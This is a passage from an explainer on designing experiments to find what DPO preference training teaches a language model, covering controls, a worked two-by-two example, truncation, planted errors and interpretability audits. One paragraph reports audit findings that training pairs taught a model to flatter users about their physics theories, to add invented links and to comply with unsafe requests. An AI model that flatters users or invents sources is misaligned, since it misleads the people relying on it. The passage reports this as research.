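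A good fit doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that a single score always fits if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two sources. Data made with the size rule meet this condition even if the larger model often writes the worse response. Pukdee and colleagues warn that pairs made by editing one response into the other may violate the condition. But that doesn't necessarily harm training, since Rao and colleagues got better results from rejected responses with added errors than from randomly selected ones.

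Missing comparisons can also look like noise. Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. Accuracy was 82% after training on UltraFeedback, 78% after SHP, and 74–75% after Anthropic-HH or PKU-SafeRLHF. The last two concentrate on safety and poorly cover the differences that mattered in the test, a gap that cleaning their labels wouldn't fill.

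## How can an experiment show what the model learned?

Suppose a model scores 50 on a test before DPO and 60 afterwards. It may have learned to reason better, to write longer answers, or to imitate the model that wrote the chosen responses. Almost any further training might also have raised the score. The score alone can't separate these explanations, because chosen and rejected responses usually differ in many ways.

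Often only a minority of pairs differ in the property developers care about. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) used the size rule to make pairs from seven combinations of models, then checked the responses against known answers. In 17.6–23.6% of the pairs, one answer was right and the other wrong. Anything the model learned from the other pairs must have come from something besides the correctness of the final answer.

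Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs in their best dataset. On maths and coding prompts, the larger model was sometimes right when the smaller one was wrong. On questions of fact, it sometimes gave more detail. They did not establish which of these differences improved the trained model. Length could also have contributed, since *Olmo 3* reports that the larger model tends to write the longer response.

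### What each control rules out

A control is an extra training run that removes one possible cause and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the chosen responses alone | Imitation accounts for the whole gain | Which differences from the rejected responses helped |
| Reversed pairs | Training on these responses helps whichever one the labels favour | Which difference between the responses mattered |
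| Zero-gap pairs | The gain doesn't need a gap in the property under study | Whether that property helps only alongside others |
| Random labels | Any DPO run on these responses helps, whatever the labels | Which difference between the responses mattered |
| Same chosen responses, different rejected ones | A wider gap helps only because the chosen responses are better | Whether the rejected responses' quality, style or source matters |
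| Matched lengths | The model gained only by changing the length of its answers | Formatting, tone and other differences |
| Random subset of equal size | Any smaller dataset would have worked as well | Which property of the selected pairs helped |

A control rules out an explanation only if its result clearly differs from the main run's. If SFT on the chosen responses matches DPO, imitation is enough to produce the gain, but DPO may still have produced it another way.

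Reversed pairs and random labels are most informative when used together. Suppose the untrained model scores 50, ordinary pairs give 56 and reversed pairs give 48. The two trained scores average 52, so 2 of the 6 points gained from ordinary pairs don't seem to depend on the labels' direction. Random labels should then give about 52. If they give 50, the effects of training and of the labels' direction don't simply add up. For example, reversed pairs might damage the model less than ordinary pairs improve it.

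Randomizing the labels keeps every difference between the responses but breaks its link with the label. Zero-gap pairs remove only the difference in the property under study and leave the other differences and their labels intact. Geng and colleagues, for example, used zero-gap pairs to show that DPO on responses with headings doesn't always add more headings.

Developers usually match lengths by discarding pairs, which also makes the dataset smaller and may leave it with easier or shorter prompts. To control for both changes, they can compare the length-matched dataset with a random subset of the original that has the same size and a similar mix of prompts. Lee and colleagues avoided differences in prompts by using the same maths problems for all four of their right-and-wrong datasets.

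Another check is to vary the models that write the responses, so that one model's habits don't always go with the same label. Curci and colleagues compared datasets made by a single pair of models with datasets that mixed several pairs. In one comparison, the average benchmark gain was 0.55 points for single pairs, 0.79 for a few pairs and 1.45 for a larger number. We would expect this if mixing models dilutes their individual habits, but nearly two-thirds of the improvement from 0.55 to 1.45 came from one of the seven benchmarks.

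### A two-by-two experiment

A factorial experiment tries every combination of possible causes, so it can reveal causes that work together, which controls that remove one cause at a time can miss. To separate length from quality, a team could take prompts with checkable answers and write a short correct response, a long correct one, a short wrong one and a long wrong one for each. The team could then combine these into four datasets in which the preferred and rejected responses differ in length, correctness, both or neither.

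In this invented example, the model scores 50 before training:

| | Same length | Chosen response longer |
|---|---|---|
| **Same quality** | 50.5 | 54 |
| **Chosen response better** | 55 | 60 |

A length gap adds 3.5 points when quality is equal and 5 points when the chosen response is better. The effect of length is the average, 4.25 points. A quality gap adds 4.5 points when the lengths are equal and 6 points when the chosen response is longer, so the effect of quality is 5.25 points.

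The interaction is the difference between the two length effects, 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 points. It measures how much more a length gap helps when there is also a quality gap. If the interaction is real, no single number describes how much of the gain is due to length. Removing the length gap from the full dataset would lower the gain by 5 points, while adding one to pairs of equal quality would raise it by only 3.5.

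To judge whether these effects are larger than chance would produce, suppose the team trains three models per cell with different random seeds, and the scores within a cell have a standard deviation of 1. Each cell's average then has a standard error of 1/√3, or 0.58. A main effect is the average of two cells minus the average of the other two, so its standard error is

√[4 × (½)² × ⅓] = 0.58.

The interaction adds or subtracts all four averages at full weight, so its standard error is twice as large:

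√[4 × ⅓] = 1.15.

The length and quality effects are more than seven times their standard errors, so the experiment shows that both gaps help. The interaction is only 1.3 times its standard error, which is too small to show that the gaps reinforce each other. If the true interaction were 1.5 points, the team would need about 14 seeds per cell for an 80% chance of detecting it. The 0.5-point gain from training on pairs with neither gap could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that training helps without either gap.

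These standard errors cover only the randomness of training. If every run uses the same pairs and test questions, a different sample of either could give different effects. The "length" effect will also include the benefit of any useful working that only the longer responses contain.

### Cutting responses short

Removing part of each response can show where the useful differences are. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) kept only the first part of every response in Skywork, a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these shortened responses with DPO. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to the AlpacaEval 2 prompts.

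| Part of each response kept | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Ordinary win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 21.45 | 22.37 |
| All | 24.90 | 23.92 |
| First 50% | 25.19 | 24.15 |
| First 40% | 24.85 | 23.57 |
| First 33% | 23.51 | 23.43 |
| First 25% | 21.13 | 20.96 |

The first half of each response was enough to produce the full gain, and the first quarter produced none. However, the full gain was only 3.5 points with length control and 1.6 without. With 805 prompts, an ordinary win rate near 24% has a standard error of up to 1.5 points, so this test could easily miss a moderate loss from truncation.

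Reward models gave similar results. Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained them on full and truncated responses from four datasets, then tested how often they picked the better response on the benchmark RewardBench. Cutting responses in half changed accuracy by less than a percentage point for Skywork, UltraFeedback and the human-written SHP. For RLHFlow, accuracy rose from 66.0% to 72.2%, entirely because accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. This is surprising because mistakes in reasoning often come late in a response.

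Truncation also narrows the length gap between responses. Cutting responses of 300 and 100 tokens in half reduces the difference from 200 tokens to 100, so some of the gains could come from reduced length bias. A better test of whether the signal is concentrated at the start would compare the first half with the second. Researchers could keep both halves as context but count only the second half's tokens in the loss. If this worked as well as training on the first half, the two halves would contain much the same information.

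The effect of truncation probably depends on the task. In the paper's main example, a prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, and each response answers in its first sentence, so truncation keeps the mistake in the rejected response. In Lu and colleagues' notebook problem, the mistake comes in the last step. Truncation would remove it and leave only valid reasoning in the rejected response, which training would then make less likely.

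Qi, Qiu and colleagues also compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 model with its SFT version, and found that their next-token predictions differed most near the start of a response. They then let the DPO model write the opening and the SFT model write the rest. For a given KL divergence from the SFT model, the resulting responses got higher reward-model scores than those produced by blending the two models' predictions throughout. This is causal evidence that the opening accounts for much of the improvement in the output. It doesn't show that the model learned only from the openings in its training data, because learning from a whole response could also change how the model begins.

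### Planting a single error

Editing a response can isolate a difference more precisely than cutting it. *Learning from One Another* introduces Delta Preference Transfer, which takes both responses from the same model and adds a small, controlled failure to the rejected one. The paper reports that the method consistently improves mathematical reasoning and matches or beats existing methods for transferring skills between models.

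For the pencil problem, the chosen response might say "84 − 15 = 69" and the rejected one "84 + 15 = 99", with the same wording elsewhere. Length and layout then can't explain the label, and DPO's direct training signal starts at the plus or minus sign, where the responses first differ.

Even here, a higher score doesn't prove that the model learned to avoid the mistake. Editing can leave other traces, such as an awkward sentence or a sudden change of style, and the model may have learned to avoid those instead. Researchers could test for this with a sham edit, in which they reword the same passage without changing its meaning and label the reworded response as rejected. If training on these pairs raised the score as much, the planted mistake wouldn't be the cause of the improvement.

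It would also help to test whether the improvement is specific. Training on planted sign errors should reduce sign errors more than, say, unit conversion errors. A similar fall in every kind of error would suggest a more general effect.

*VisualDeltas* (2026) creates preference pairs without editing the text, by giving a 7-billion-parameter model a high-quality and a low-quality version of the same image and treating the answer to the high-quality version as chosen. Training on these pairs raised accuracy on WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, by 0.75 points from 66.40. Keeping only pairs where the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong raised it by 3.50 points. Training on pairs that preferred a 32-billion-parameter model's answer to the 7-billion-parameter model's raised it by 4.15 points. Much of the benefit therefore seems to depend on selecting for correctness, although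 the selection also changes which questions the model trains on.

### Reading concepts from the data

The methods so far require researchers to guess in advance which difference matters. In an audit, they search the data for candidate differences instead. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which describes a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as refusal or religious writing.

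*SparseRM* (2025) used such features to separate preferred from dispreferred responses on TruthfulQA. Four of the ten most prominent features concerned whether a statement was correct. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) sorted a reward model's features by their correlation with human preferences. Both papers identify features that correlate with preference labels, but finding out what DPO learns from those labels requires training a model with it.

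Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci, the data released with Olmo 3, first with SFT and then with DPO. They cite *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva and colleagues, 2025) as earlier work on describing datasets with interpretability tools, and present the check against a full-scale training run as their own advance.

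Bhalla and colleagues' global audit groups pairs by the concepts that appear in either response, then measures whether each concept appears more often in the chosen or the rejected response. Suppose that, among pairs about unsafe requests, refusal appears only in the chosen response in 10% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 40%. The balance is −0.30. The audit then subtracts the balance in the rest of the dataset to correct for general effects, such as longer chosen responses activating more features. If that second balance is zero, the audit predicts that DPO will make refusals rarer on unsafe requests. Bhalla and colleagues kept only results with the same sign in both halves of the data.

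To check the predictions, the researchers sampled responses from the model before and after DPO and measured how each concept had changed. The global audit's predictions explained 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A second audit, which looked for concepts tied to particular groups of prompts, explained 58%. Many of those groups made up only about 0.1% of the data.

The audits also revealed problems that a benchmark average could hide. Some chosen responses complied with unsafe requests, and the model was less safe after DPO. Other pairs taught the model to flatter users about their physics theories or to add links, almost all invented, to answers on sensitive subjects.

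Concepts often occur together, so a good prediction doesn't prove cause. Bhalla and colleagues therefore changed the training in several ways. In one experiment, they rewrote the SFT responses for 5% of prompts to show a chosen trait, such as overconfidence or a habit of mentioning goblins. They also created DPO pairs for 5% of prompts in which only the chosen response showed the trait. The models picked up the traits, so a small share of the data can cause a habit. The experiment doesn't show how much DPO contributed, because SFT taught the same trait.

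They then tried to prevent the model from learning specific habits. One method, reward shaping, replaces the reward r with

r − λs,

where s measures how strongly a response expresses the concept and λ sets the size of the correction. This is the same idea as Park and colleagues' length term. Another method removes the tokens that express the concept from training. Both worked well against excessive formatting, but correcting for one feature, such as bold text, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emojis. The experiment therefore shows that the model learned a formatting style more clearly than it shows the effect of any one feature.

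Reward shaping also made four models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, more likely to refuse harmful requests, while largely preserving DPO's gains in accuracy. It was less effective against habits tied to particular prompts. Of the four such habits that Bhalla and colleagues targeted, only the invented links fell by a statistically significant amount.

Bhalla and colleagues removed the DPO pairs that matched patterns for questionable fan fiction, but DPO still made the model more inclined to write it. The removed pairs therefore can't be the only cause. The researchers found far more examples of such fiction in the SFT data, and suggest that DPO on related pairs strengthened a habit the model already had.

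### Does DPO add one direction to the activations?

Another approach compares the model's activations before and after training. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) claims that DPO mostly moves the activations in a single direction, much like adding a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour.

Their argument begins with how a model chooses its next token. Let h be the final-layer activations and e_a the output vector for token a. The model's score for a is the dot product of h and e_a, so

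log π(a) − log π(b) = h · (e_a − e_b).

If a is the chosen token and b the rejected one, moving h in the direction e_a − e_b increases the gap fastest.

*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the direction in the formula changes whenever the two tokens change, so different pairs can push the model in different directions. One pair may differ first at a minus sign and another at the first word of a refusal. The formula is also exact only where the two responses first diverge, because later tokens follow different text. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (2024) proves that one training step on a simple preference loss is equivalent to steering, but a DPO run can take thousands of steps.

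Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on OpenAssistant and Anthropic-HH. For each new prompt, they measured how DPO had shifted the final-layer activations and compared that shift with the average shift. The cosine similarity was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, where 1 means the same direction. When they broke the shifts down into independent directions, the second strongest was typically less than a tenth as strong as the strongest.

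This is strong agreement, but it leaves room for differences between prompts. At a cosine of 0.94, the part of the shift perpendicular to the average is 34% as long as the whole shift, and it could contain much of what the model learned about particular tasks.

To test causation, Raina and colleagues moved the activations along the direction. Adding the direction to the original model's activations improved alignment and toxicity scores up to a point, after which the text drifted away from the request. Subtracting the average shift from the DPO model's activations almost restored the original behaviour.

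The subtraction is less informative than it seems. If every shift is close to the average, subtracting the average must nearly restore the original activations, whatever the direction represents. The paper reports no comparison with subtracting a random vector of the same length, which would show whether any change of that size has similar effects. Measuring the shift after SFT, or after DPO with random labels, would show whether the pattern is specific to learning preferences.

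Other evidence suggests that one direction won't describe every behaviour equally well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) tested vectors for 36 datasets, each made from 250 pairs, and found that steering worked best when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues choose which features to adjust based on the prompt, and report better MT-Bench results without changing the model's weights. It is also uncertain where in the model the change occurs. Raina and colleagues emphasise the upper layers, while *Alignment may be localized* reports that a causal test of one model traced preference alignment to a few circuits in the middle layers.

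Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model how to behave, not what to believe. Their experiments don't test this directly, because a shift in the final layers could accompany either kind of change. A single direction also doesn't show which feature of the data produced it. Researchers could learn more by measuring the shift separately in each cell of the two-by-two experiment. If the shift from ordinary data closely matched the shift from the length-only pairs, length would be a likely cause.

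### A protocol for a small team

A team with a small model and a few thousand prompts could combine these methods as follows:

1. **State the claim and choose the main test before training.** "Better reasoning in the chosen responses raises accuracy on new maths problems" is specific enough to be wrong. Record answer length and formatting as well, and decide how large an effect would matter.
2. **Inspect the pairs.** Compare length, layout, correctness and source between chosen and rejected responses, and check a random sample of labels. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* found that size-rule labels agreed with known answers in 84.5–89.1% of search pairs but only 66.3–66.8% of reasoning pairs, counting only pairs where one answer was right.
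3. **Build the four datasets.** Use the same prompts and, if possible, the same model for both responses. Vary the property in the claim and its most likely confounder, then check that changing one hasn't also changed the other.
4. **Fix the training rules.** Use the same number of pairs and steps in every cell, give each cell the same amount of tuning, and choose saved models with data that plays no part in the final test.
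5. **Train three seeds per cell.** These 12 runs give the two main effects and an estimate of the variation between runs. Use that estimate to decide whether an interaction is worth more seeds.
6. **Add controls for the remaining explanations.** Random labels test for a general effect of training, and SFT on the chosen responses tests for imitation. With three seeds each, they bring the total to 18 runs. If the claim is about a way of selecting pairs, add a random subset of equal size.
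7. **Test on new prompts and report every cell.** Include the untrained model, the results for each seed and any measures that got worse. Where a judge model scores the answers, hide which run produced them and swap their order.
8. **Audit the data for causes the team didn't expect.** If a concept looks important, remove the pairs that express it and train again. Compare the result with a run that removes the same number of pairs at random.
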